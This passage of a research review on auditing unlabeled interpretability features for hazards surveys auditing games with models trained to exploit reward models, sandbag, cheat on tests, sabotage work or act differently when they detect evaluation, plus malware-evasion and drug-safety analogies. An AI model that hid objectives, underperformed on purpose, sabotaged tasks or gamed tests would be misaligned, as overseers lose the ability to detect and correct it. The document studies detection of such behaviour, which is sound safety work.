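4. The organisers compare the verdicts with the truth. The share of planted hazards that the auditors missed is the miss rate, and the share of clean models that they flagged is the false-alarm rate.

The auditors must not know which models have planted hazards, because people who know the answer can usually find evidence for it. The test must also include clean models to measure false alarms, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a hazard.

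An audit that finds 20 out of 20 independent hazards could still miss about 14% of hazards. If m is the true miss rate, the chance of finding all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰, which equals 5% when m = 13.9%. The same calculation applies to clean readings of F.

| Planted hazards, all found | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With a miss rate of 14%, about 0.9 of the 6.6 hazardous features expected in F's dictionary would pass the audit, and there is a 60% chance that at least one would. The same formula applies to false alarms, so an audit that flags none of 20 clean features could still have a false-alarm rate of 14%. At that rate, reviewers would have to check about 9,100 harmless features in F's dictionary.

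### Finding a hidden objective

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran earlier that year. Four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Three teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but all four teams were looking for the same hazard, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would miss a different one.

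Auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a language model agent took their place. It found the objective in 13% of its runs, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the rates may be lower on other models. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were the most important for winning.

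How much sparse autoencoder features helped the agents depended heavily on the data used to train the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on documents that described the planted biases, but failed with one trained without them. The researchers suspect that the features may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating training data. An auditor looking for an unknown hazard wouldn't know which documents to train the dictionary on.

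Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with tools trained only on general data. One was a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct it from that description. An agent won if it showed that the model had learned that its odd behaviors exploited errors in reward models.

Without access to the training data, agents with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. An auditor could therefore label several features correctly and still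 not identify the model's objective.

Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about reward models, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

Natural language autoencoders don't need labels, but each description covers a whole activation, and nobody can tell which part of the activation produced which sentence. The descriptions also contain many false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred on nearby tokens were more reliable. The auditor could describe each of F's 1,200 activations with and without F's contribution and look for themes that disappear when it is removed. This could suggest what F does,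 but finding no difference would be weak evidence that F is harmless.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* covers many more hazards, with 14 planted behaviours that include flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations about AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one other tool. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

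| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Steering models towards honesty hurt the audit because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

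Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped considerably with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had features, because those for AI governance and regulation gave it topics to ask about. With either of two prompting tools, it found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

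In another case the features were relevant, but the agent failed to use them. The model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases, and one of its active features was about the format of programming-contest problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not find the cheating.

Features like F probably would not have affected these results. The tool collected the most active features on 50 prompts, and a language model then discarded places in the text where those features had no common theme. This filtering makes sense when looking for clues, since features with no common theme are often noise. But F has no description, so it can't contribute to a theme, and it probably wouldn't fire on so few prompts.

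The benchmark also covers only 14 behaviours, although each set of tools had 896 runs. Success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. Repeated runs measure how reliably the agent finds the same hazard, but they don't show how it would do on a new one. An agent that found all 14 every time could still have a miss rate of 19% on new behaviours.

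### Clean models and false alarms

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. The games in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* include clean models, and the auditors did badly on them.

In the main game, the auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. They classified only one correctly. They flagged all three benign models, caught one sandbagging model and judged the other to be the only model fit to deploy. One of the benign models was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had and knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that guessing would average.

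The paper notes that the auditors probably exaggerated their suspicions, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to get credit for catching a sandbagging model. Even so, they had no reliable way to tell a suspicious model from an odd one. They had made no false alarms in an earlier trial game, in which the benign models had no misleading quirks. An audit tested only on clean models without such quirks may therefore seem more accurate than it is.

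The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied a public dictionary to the two sandbagging models. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active, and they were more active than in the original model they were both made from. The researchers disagreed about how much this would have helped the blinded auditors.

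Judging by the results, the doubts seem stronger. The researchers knew which models were sandbagging when they looked at the features, and they did not examine the features of any of the three benign models. In the original model, the most active feature on the test questions had a label about explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor who saw this in an unfamiliar model might have concluded that it was sandbagging.

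Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar false alarm when they used natural language autoencoders to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, but both were about designing tests, so it had probably detected the topic of testing rather than a belief that the conversation was a test.

Auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly.

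The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly rated individual transcripts from the other two, but these ratings were hard to spot among thousands of others. The human found those two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

This test was easier than the sandbagging game because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. It was also so small that finding all three hazards still allows a miss rate as high as 63%, and clearing both benign models allows a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

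### Whether planted hazards resemble natural ones

The miss rate from an auditing game applies to a real audit only if the planted hazards are about as hard to find as real ones. Planted hazards could be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal representations, and that researchers can often interpret the change. A behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be spread more widely across those representations. The same concern applies to the objectives that Wu and Che planted to test their reference atlas.

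Planted hazards could also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. The sandbagging models underperformed without any visible reasoning, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly. A model that developed the behaviour on its own might have to reason about when to underperform, and an auditor could read that reasoning.

The *AuditBench* results suggest that the origin of a hazard greatly affects how easily an audit finds it. Average success across tools was 51.3% in the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose faults arose naturally.

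Some evidence suggests that success with planted hazards doesn't carry over to other tasks. Anthropic tested three interpretability tools that had each helped in earlier games with specially trained models. In the new test, a language model had to make predictions about a target model, using transcripts and five calls to one of the tools. None of the tools made the predictions better than they were with transcripts alone, across two target models and three families of predictor.

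Auditors could partly avoid this problem by collecting natural faults whose causes are now known. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the cause in the training data, where somebody had translated prompts into English but not their answers. They already knew about the behaviour, so this was not a blind test, but a developer could give the same early model to auditors who had never heard of the fault and see whether they found it.

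### Why finding a clue is easier than clearing a feature

A more basic problem is that these games test whether auditors can find something wrong with a whole model, but certifying F requires them to be right about one feature. Finding something wrong with a model is much easier, because the auditor needs only one good clue.

If a planted behaviour uses 30 features and the auditor has an independent 10% chance of recognising each one as suspicious, the probability of recognising at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The auditor would catch almost every planted model while missing 90% of the hazardous features. A high score in an auditing game therefore doesn't show that the auditor can reliably clear individual features.

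When features helped in *AuditBench*, it was because their descriptions mentioned AI regulation, so those successes don't show that an auditor can judge a feature that has no description.

### Hiding the labels of known hazards

Researchers could measure how safely an audit clears unlabeled features by hiding the labels of features they know are hazardous and counting how many the audit clears.

They would have to know about each hazard from something other than the audit's own tests. If they chose features because ablating them prevented a harm, the ablation test would catch every one by design. One solution is to train models in which a chosen feature causes a harmless marker phrase, and to count that phrase as a declared harm. The experiment could then run as follows:

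1. Researchers choose 300 hazardous features and 300 harmless ones, matched for layer, strength and firing rate, and with about as many exemplars as F.
2. They remove any directions made from the same hazards from the library used for screening, so that the screen can't compare a feature with itself.
3. They give one team the features with labels and another team the same features without labels. Neither team knows how many are hazardous.
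4. Both teams run the whole audit and use the same rule to decide which features to clear.

The results might look like this:

| Team | Hazardous features cleared | Harmless features not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 6 of 300 (2%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |
| Without labels | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |

In this invented example, the audit performs well only when it has labels. The 20% miss rate is the one that applies to F. The audit would also fail to clear more than 3,000 harmless features in F's dictionary.

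The experiment would be laborious but feasible. At ten seconds per exemplar, each team would need 500 hours to read 300 exemplars for each of 600 features, about twice as long as the auditors had in the sandbagging game. Language model agents could do much of the reading, and researchers could run them repeatedly with different tools.

But hiding a feature's label doesn't make the feature as hard to understand as F. F has no label because its exemplars show no clear pattern. A known malware feature probably fires on obvious malware, so the auditors could work out its label in minutes. The experiment therefore needs hazardous features whose exemplars are misleading or unclear. One candidate is the feature Dupre la Tour and Mossing found, which had exemplars about politics but made a model's replies inflammatory.

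Researchers should also ask the auditors to guess each hidden label, and report results separately for features whose labels they guessed correctly and those they didn't. Suppose the team without labels correctly guessed the labels of 200 of the 300 hazardous features and cleared none of those 200. All 60 mistakes would then come from the other 100 features, and the miss rate for features like F would be 60%.

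## How malware analysts and drug developers claim absence of harm

Malware analysts and drug developers have to decide whether an unfamiliar program or molecule is safe before they can explain everything about it. Over several decades, they have worked out rules for making these decisions, but some of what they cleared turned out to be harmful. An auditor judging the hypothetical feature F can learn from both the rules and the failures.

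### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He then proved that no detector can classify every program correctly. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect detector, D. An attacker can write a program that runs D on itself and then acts as follows:

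1. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
2. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

Detecting a virus by watching what a program does has the same problem as detecting it by reading the code. Cohen points out that a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable program) meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only on particular inputs, so the detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which he had just proved impossible.

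The theorem still allows useful detectors, but they must sometimes raise false alarms, miss viruses or return no verdict. Cohen also notes that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that detects it. His example virus marks infected files with "1234567" on the first line, so a scanner can stop any file that starts that way from running. An attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it by changing the mark to "123456".

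Cohen's proof doesn't transfer directly to F because it concerns general-purpose programs, which can run forever and can contain the detector. One pass through a transformer ends after a fixed number of steps, and only a finite number of texts fit into its input, so the obstacle to checking them all is the amount of computation required. The theorem matters more if the model can write and run programs, because somebody has to judge those programs too.

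### What analysts do instead

Malware analysts combine several methods. Scanners search files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, like the "1234567" in Cohen's example. Static analysis examines a program without running it, such as by listing the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code. Analysts also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and record what it does. Signatures miss new malware, static analysis can miss code that the program unpacks only when it runs, and a sandbox shows only what happened during that run.

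Reputation is evidence about where a program came from. Attigah and Igbe (2026) collected 44,804 malicious Mac programs and 44,457 that no scanner had flagged for *MALET & Katalina*. A recognised authority had certified the developer's signature on 85% of the unflagged programs and 6.4% of the malicious ones. If most of the unflagged programs are harmless, a certified signature reduces the odds that a program is malicious by a factor of about 13.

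That is strong evidence, but attackers can get signatures too. Apple's automated security check approved one password-stealing program in July 2025, before anyone had reported it. The program first appeared six weeks later on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through about 70 companies' scanners.

The strictest method is an allow list, under which a computer runs only approved programs and blocks all others, even if nobody has proved them harmful. This works when people can do their jobs with a short list of programs.

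### How a file gets the label "benign"

Researchers who train malware detectors need large collections of harmless files, and they can't examine millions by hand. Most of them treat a file as benign if few or no scanners on VirusTotal flag it. They don't agree on how many scanners must flag a file before it counts as malicious.

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 93 papers that described their labelling method and found that 50 called a file malicious if at least one scanner flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of Android apps, recommends a threshold of four scanners. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) requires flags from five scanners with no known business relationship, and *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) requires flags from ten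 scanners. The same file can get different labels under these rules.

| Source of the rule | Malicious if flagged by | Benign if flagged by | A file flagged by three scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common rule in the survey by Zhu and colleagues | 1 or more | None | Malicious |
| *MH-1M* | 4 or more | 3 or fewer | Benign |
| Joyce and colleagues | 5 or more, unrelated | None, at least 30 days after first submission | Left out |
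| *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution* | 10 or more | None | No label |

Leaving out the doubtful files is sensible when training a detector, because the remaining labels are more accurate. It also makes the task look easier than it is, since a detector is most likely to fail on the doubtful files.

Labels also change over time. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 new Windows files, submitted them to VirusTotal every day for 13 months, and recorded the results from 65 scanners. About 7,200 of the files had no detections at first, but only 19% of those went undetected by every scanner for the whole period.

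This figure understates how stable the labels were, because more than two-thirds of all changes were glitches that soon reversed, usually the next day. Without the glitches, about 73% of the initially clean files stayed clean. Requiring two scanners to agree helped even more, and only 3% of all files then changed label. Zhu and colleagues warn that a stable label can still be wrong. Some scanners' results even changed from one day to the next without any recorded update.

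A file that 65 scanners leave unflagged has also passed fewer than 65 independent checks. Six of the scanners gave nearly identical sequences of labels on 98% of the files, so if one of them misses a piece of malware, the other five probably will too.

Zhu and colleagues tested scanners' accuracy by disguising known ransomware with two commercial tools that scramble a program's code. After more than three months, only about a quarter of the scanners caught nearly all the samples disguised with one of the tools. About three-quarters of the scanners raised false alarms on harmless programs scrambled in the same way. Many scanners apparently reacted to the scrambling rather than to what the program did. The test used only four original ransomware programs, so these rates may not apply to other malware.

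### Clean files that turned out to be malware

Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no scanner flagged at first but that at least five flagged on a later scan. They could identify these files only because of the later detections. Any malware that every scanner missed on the later scan too went into the collection as benign, and nobody knows how much there was.

Some malware stays undetected for much longer than 30 days. Attigah and Igbe describe a Mac program linked to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, that was on VirusTotal for 15 months before any scanner flagged it. A researcher who had waited a year before labelling it would still have called it benign. Errors also happen in the other direction. *LAMDA* (2025) reports that some Android apps first labelled malicious were later relabelled benign.

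Attigah and Igbe do not treat a lack of detections as proof that a program is benign. They call an unflagged program "high-confidence benign" only if it also has evidence of a trustworthy origin, such as a certified signature together with Apple's approval, and no known connection with abuse. Of the 44,457 unflagged programs, 25,835 qualified. They say even this label describes trust and is not ground truth.

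They then compared the remaining unflagged programs with known malware on five features of code structure, such as function names, and found 2,890 that matched. In one example, two copies of a fake perfume shop contacted the same web address and differed only in the type of processor they ran on. Fourteen scanners flagged one copy, and none flagged the other. The matches are a good reason to withdraw the benign label from these programs until somebody has examined them, though the matches don't prove that all 2,890 are malicious.

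### Code that waits for a trigger

Sandbox tests are weakest against programs that do no harm until a particular condition is met. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) gives three examples. The MyDoom worm attacked websites on particular dates, some password stealers record keystrokes only on particular websites, and hijacked computers often do nothing until they receive a command.

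Suppose a program does harm on only one day of the year. An analyst who runs it once, with the computer's clock set to a random date, has a 0.3% chance of seeing the harm. A hundred runs on random dates raise the chance to 24%, and trying all 365 dates makes it certain. If the program instead waits for a secret 128-bit command, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, too many for repeated runs to help.

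The analyst can do better by looking for the condition that triggers the harm. A program that acts on a particular date has to check the date somewhere in its code. *TriggerScope* searches Android apps for suspicious checks of the time, the location or incoming text messages. It found every case in a set of malware known to use triggers, and raised false alarms on about 36 of 9,582 benign apps (0.38%). That is an impressive result for known kinds of trigger, but we can't infer from it how well the tool would do against an attacker who had studied it.

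### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression package that many Linux systems include. In March 2024 a software engineer found a backdoor in it and reported it to a security mailing list (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The backdoor affected the program that lets people log in to a server remotely.

Freund was not looking for an attack when he noticed, over several weeks, that logins on his test systems used too much processing time and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving odd warnings. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, but he reported finding the backdoor in the project's own official releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

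Each of the usual methods had a weakness here. Part of the backdoor was only in the downloadable release files, so reading the public source code would not have revealed all of it. Patrakov (2024), replying on the same mailing list, listed two files that held most of the attack in scrambled form. They were among the project's test files, where a damaged or meaningless file looks normal. Reputation was misleading because the release came from the project itself. The backdoor installed itself only in certain builds of the package for 64-bit Linux, so a sandbox test of a different build would have found nothing.

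The attack failed because its makers had not managed to hide a side effect, which is a good reason to investigate small anomalies even when they seem unrelated to security. The case does not show that side effects usually expose backdoors, since we hear only about the backdoors that somebody found.

### Testing a drug against other targets

A drug usually works by binding to one protein, its target. It may also bind to other proteins, which can cause side effects. Drug companies check for this with a secondary pharmacology panel, a set of laboratory tests of the drug on proteins where binding is known to cause side effects.

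Bowes and colleagues (2012), in *Reducing safety-related drug attrition*, pooled the experience of four large companies and recommended a minimum panel of 44 targets. More than half belong to one large family of receptors that carry signals into cells. The panel also includes hERG, a channel in heart cells. A drug that blocks it can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

Some targets are on the panel because of past disasters. The weight-loss drug fenfluramine damaged patients' heart valves, and its makers withdrew it in 1997. Researchers later traced the damage to a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2B, which is now on the panel. The panel is therefore good at preventing known harms from recurring, but its 44 proteins are only about 0.2% of the roughly 20,000 that human genes encode. Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology and its impact on the safety of new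 medicines*, surveyed 18 companies and found that their panels differed substantially. They also identified targets with known safety problems that most panels leave out.

Almost any drug will bind to something on the panel at a high enough concentration, so companies compare that concentration with the one in a patient's blood. The usual laboratory measure is the IC50, the concentration that blocks half of a target's activity. The safety margin is

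margin = off-target IC50 / highest free concentration in the blood

"Free" molecules are those not attached to proteins in the blood, and only they can act on a target. If a drug reaches 1 micromolar in the blood and 95% of it is attached, the free concentration is 0.05 micromolar. If its IC50 for hERG is 3 micromolar, the margin is 3/0.05, or 60. In 2003, Redfern and colleagues proposed a provisional minimum margin of 30 for hERG, after comparing many drugs' margins with their records of causing dangerous heart rhythms.

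The margin also gives an estimate of the effect. With simple binding, a free concentration c blocks a share c/(c + IC50) of the target's activity. In this example the share is 0.05/3.05, or 1.6%. If another medicine stopped the body from clearing the drug and raised the free concentration tenfold, the share would be 0.5/3.5, or 14%. A company that reports a margin of 60 admits that the drug affects hERG, but claims that the effect is too small to matter at the doses people will take.

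### Clearing an impurity without testing it

Medicines contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, some of which could cause cancer by damaging DNA. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, covers these impurities in its M7 guideline.

Under M7, a company can clear an impurity based on its chemical structure alone. The company has to check the structure with two complementary computer methods. One applies rules that experts wrote about dangerous groups of atoms, and the other is a statistical model trained on past test results. If neither raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity as being of no mutagenic concern and doesn't have to test it further for DNA damage. A negative result in a standard test on bacteria can overrule an alert.

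Requiring two kinds of method makes sense because copies of one method would share its mistakes. Suppose each method misses 20% of dangerous impurities. Together they would miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but still 20% if they always made the same mistakes, like the six scanners that nearly always agreed. Real methods will be somewhere in between, since researchers developed both kinds from much of the same chemistry.

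M7 also has a rule based on exposure. An impurity that might damage DNA is generally acceptable if the patient takes no more than 1.5 micrograms of it a day for life. The guideline associates this limit with at most one extra cancer in 100,000 people. For treatment lasting up to a month, the limit rises to 120 micrograms a day.

Researchers can calculate a limit for a chemical they have tested on animals. They start from the daily dose that gives tumours to half of the animals and assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. They then divide that dose by 50,000 to reduce the risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100,000. A starting dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram gives a limit of 1 microgram per kilogram, or 50 micrograms a day for a person who weighs 50 kilograms. The general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day comes from applying this kind of calculation to a large collection of known carcinogens, so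 it can cover untested chemicals.

M7 excludes a few groups of highly potent chemicals, including the nitrosamines, from the general limit because even 1.5 micrograms a day could carry a much higher risk. A company therefore has to know enough about an impurity's structure to rule those groups out.

### Showing that a trial could have found an effect

Another ICH guideline, E14, covers drugs that delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. Doctors measure the delay by the QT interval on an electrocardiogram, corrected for heart rate. A large delay can lead to a fatal heart rhythm.

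E14 counts a trial as negative only if the data rule out an effect of 10 milliseconds. The researchers compare the drug with a placebo at several times after the dose, find the largest average difference, and calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound for it. If the largest difference is 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 2, the upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or 7.3, and the drug passes. With a standard error of 4, the bound is 10.6 and the drug fails, even though the measured effect is the same and isn't statistically significant. This one-sided test is half of the equivalence test an auditor can use for ablation.

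A low upper bound could also mean that the trial was bad at measuring the QT interval. Researchers therefore normally give some participants a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the interval slightly. If the trial doesn't detect the antibiotic's effect, its negative result for the new drug doesn't count. The control's effect should be fairly close to 5 milliseconds, the level at which regulators start to worry, because a trial that can detect only huge effects could miss one of that size.

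Under the guideline, researchers should also test the drug at well above the normal dose where it is safe, since some patients will end up with unusually high concentrations. They should count the individuals whose interval became very long or increased a lot, because the average increase can be small even when a few people have dangerous reactions.

### A drug trial that ended in a death

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug that blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's natural cannabis-like substances. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat et al., 2016) describes its first human trial, in Rennes, France. By the start of 2016, 84 healthy volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams or repeated daily doses of up to 20 milligrams, without serious harm. Six more then started taking 50 milligrams a day. After several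 days, one of the six fell ill and later died, and others developed neurological symptoms.

The 84 earlier volunteers were weak evidence about this group because none of them had taken 50 milligrams daily. Even if they all had, 84 results without harm would still be consistent with a rate of harm of up to 3.6%, by the rule of three. A single dose of 100 milligrams had seemed safe, so the harm probably depended on repeated use.

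Van Esbroeck and colleagues (2017), in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, looked for proteins other than FAAH that the drug affected. They used a chemical probe that attaches to the active enzymes of an entire family, including FAAH, but can't attach to an enzyme the drug has already blocked. This let them test many enzymes at once without first guessing which ones mattered.

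The drug changed the fats in human nerve cells grown in the laboratory and blocked several fat-processing enzymes that a more selective FAAH drug, already tested in trials, did not. None of these enzymes is on the panel of 44 targets that Bowes and colleagues recommended. These off-target effects are a plausible cause of the volunteers' injuries, especially since other drugs of this type had not caused such injuries, but the exact cause is still unknown.

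### Which rules carry over to network features

Malware analysts and drug regulators did not write their rules for neural networks, so the comparison below is an analogy, not a finding from either field. How well it holds depends mostly on four differences.

| | Malware | Drugs | Feature F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dose limit? | No | Yes, the prescribed dose | Only a highest activation seen so far, which nothing enforces |
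| Is there a bounded list of targets? | No | Yes, human proteins, though companies test few of them | The later features in a dictionary can be listed, but the harmful outputs can't |
| Is there an adversary? | Yes | No | Possibly, through training data or attack prompts |
| Can anyone monitor it after release? | Yes, through new scans and withdrawn certificates | Yes, through reports of side effects | Yes, by computing F on every token |

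E14's combination of an upper bound and a positive control transfers best to feature audits. Suppose the auditor wants to show that ablating F changes the log-odds of a hazardous answer by less than 0.1. The same experiment should also ablate a control feature known to change them by about 0.1, using a similar number of prompts. If the experiment doesn't detect the control's effect, its result for F doesn't count. The auditor should choose the control in advance.

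Safety margins carry over less well from drug development to model features. The auditor could steer the model with F at increasing strengths, find the lowest strength that produces a hazardous answer, and divide it by F's highest normal activation. If F normally reaches 8 and hazardous answers start at 24, the margin is 3. A margin of 60 would be more reassuring, but nobody could measure it because steering can break the model at a few times the normal activation. A small change in F could also have a large effect on an unusual prompt, whereas a drug's effect usually rises smoothly with dose.

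F's rarity does not justify applying M7's exposure limit to it. Each firing can be at full strength, and one might be enough to cause harm. The limit also relies on animal tests of many known carcinogens, and there is no comparable collection of hazardous features for calculating a safe level for an unknown one.

The rule about two complementary predictions could work if auditors had something like the bacteria test to check the predictions against. One prediction might come from F's write direction and the other from its exemplars. An auditor can't say how often both would miss the same hazard until someone has tested them on many features with known effects. Two language models that read the same exemplars would complement each other poorly, for the same reason as two scanners from one company.

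Like malware analysts, the auditor can treat "no detections" as a temporary label. If F passes, the auditor should record the date and the tools used, and repeat the screen when the library of hazard directions grows. The auditor also needs a third label besides hazardous and benign, because an audit can't leave out doubtful cases the way Joyce and colleagues did.

Reputation is a poor guide to whether a feature is benign. A reference atlas like Wu and Che's works somewhat like an allow list, except that nobody has approved the features in it. A strict allow list would require switching off every unlabeled feature, which would probably ruin the model.

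Triggers are harder to find in a network than in an ordinary program. An Android app that activates on a certain date has to contain a check for that date, which *TriggerScope* can look for, while a network may spread the same check over thousands of weights. If an attacker could have influenced the training data, the auditor faces the same problem as a malware analyst. If there was no attacker, the drug rules are the better model, because a molecule doesn't behave differently to pass a test.

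Ablating a single firing of F is like testing a single dose in the Rennes trial. In a long conversation, F may fire hundreds of times, and its effects could build up through the tokens the model has already written. The auditor should therefore also ablate F throughout conversations, starting with those in which it fires most often.

Features are easier to monitor after release than drugs. A drug company has to wait for doctors and patients to report side effects, and may never learn about most of them. A model's operator can compute F's activation on every token with one extra dot product per token, and can record every conversation in which F fires more strongly than it ever did in the audit.

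## Evidence standards proposed for claims that danger is absent

Drug regulators can reject a negative result from a trial that failed to detect the effect of its positive control. No established standard of this kind seems to exist for unlabeled features. But researchers have proposed standards for claims about whole models, and an auditor can adapt parts of them to the hypothetical feature F.

### Which claims behaviour can settle

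Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared the claims about AI systems used in 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with what outside testers can check. They concluded that all 21 relied on at least some claims that independent testers could not fully verify. They checked only four of the 21 against the original text, so their reading of individual rules may contain errors.

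One proposal divides safety claims into two kinds. Decomposable claims, such as a limit on bias or on a narrow capability, break down into properties that testers can measure from outputs. Claims of latent absence state that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Behavioural tests can't settle these claims, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one.

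Models seem to recognise some tests. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports signs that the model recognised an evaluation in 7.6% of its turns in automated behavioural tests, usually without mentioning it. In internal coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. Both figures rely partly on a tool that describes activations in words, and its descriptions can include false details.

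The claim about F is mostly decomposable, since it states an upper limit on how often F causes declared outputs in ordinary conversations. If the auditor shortened it to "F plays no part in deception", it would become a claim of latent absence, and the same evidence would no longer support it. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim fragile, though not necessarily false, if independent testers can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim.

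### A protocol with thresholds fixed in advance

For claims that behaviour can't settle, one proposal is to add internal evidence to the voluntary tests that outside organisations already run before some models are released. The developer first makes a specific claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. It then supplies ordinary refusal rates and three further kinds of evidence.

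| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple classifier can tell from the model's activations which prompts call for a refusal | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Ablating certain components makes the model refuse less | A change of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Before-and-after comparison | The probe direction or mechanism emerged during safety training | Any positive difference |

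AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The 0.95 minimum is based on experiments in which deception probes scored 0.96 to 0.999, so it is only a rough guide for a refusal probe.

An independent body sets minimum standards before the evaluation, and the developer and tester can agree only on stricter ones. The tester then reruns the developer's code in a secure computing environment, which keeps the weights secret. The two sides also agree in advance on a computing limit, such as one day on a single H100 chip, so that the tester can't search indefinitely for a failure and the developer can't keep using more computation to get a pass.

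Finally, the tester publishes the result even if the evidence fails to reproduce. This rule would matter just as much for F. Suppose ten auditors test a feature that is just over its limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. There is about a 40% chance that at least one passes it, and a reader who sees only the audits that passed the feature would not know that the others failed it.

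Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They say full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters is aspirational, as are comparisons that need the model from before safety training.

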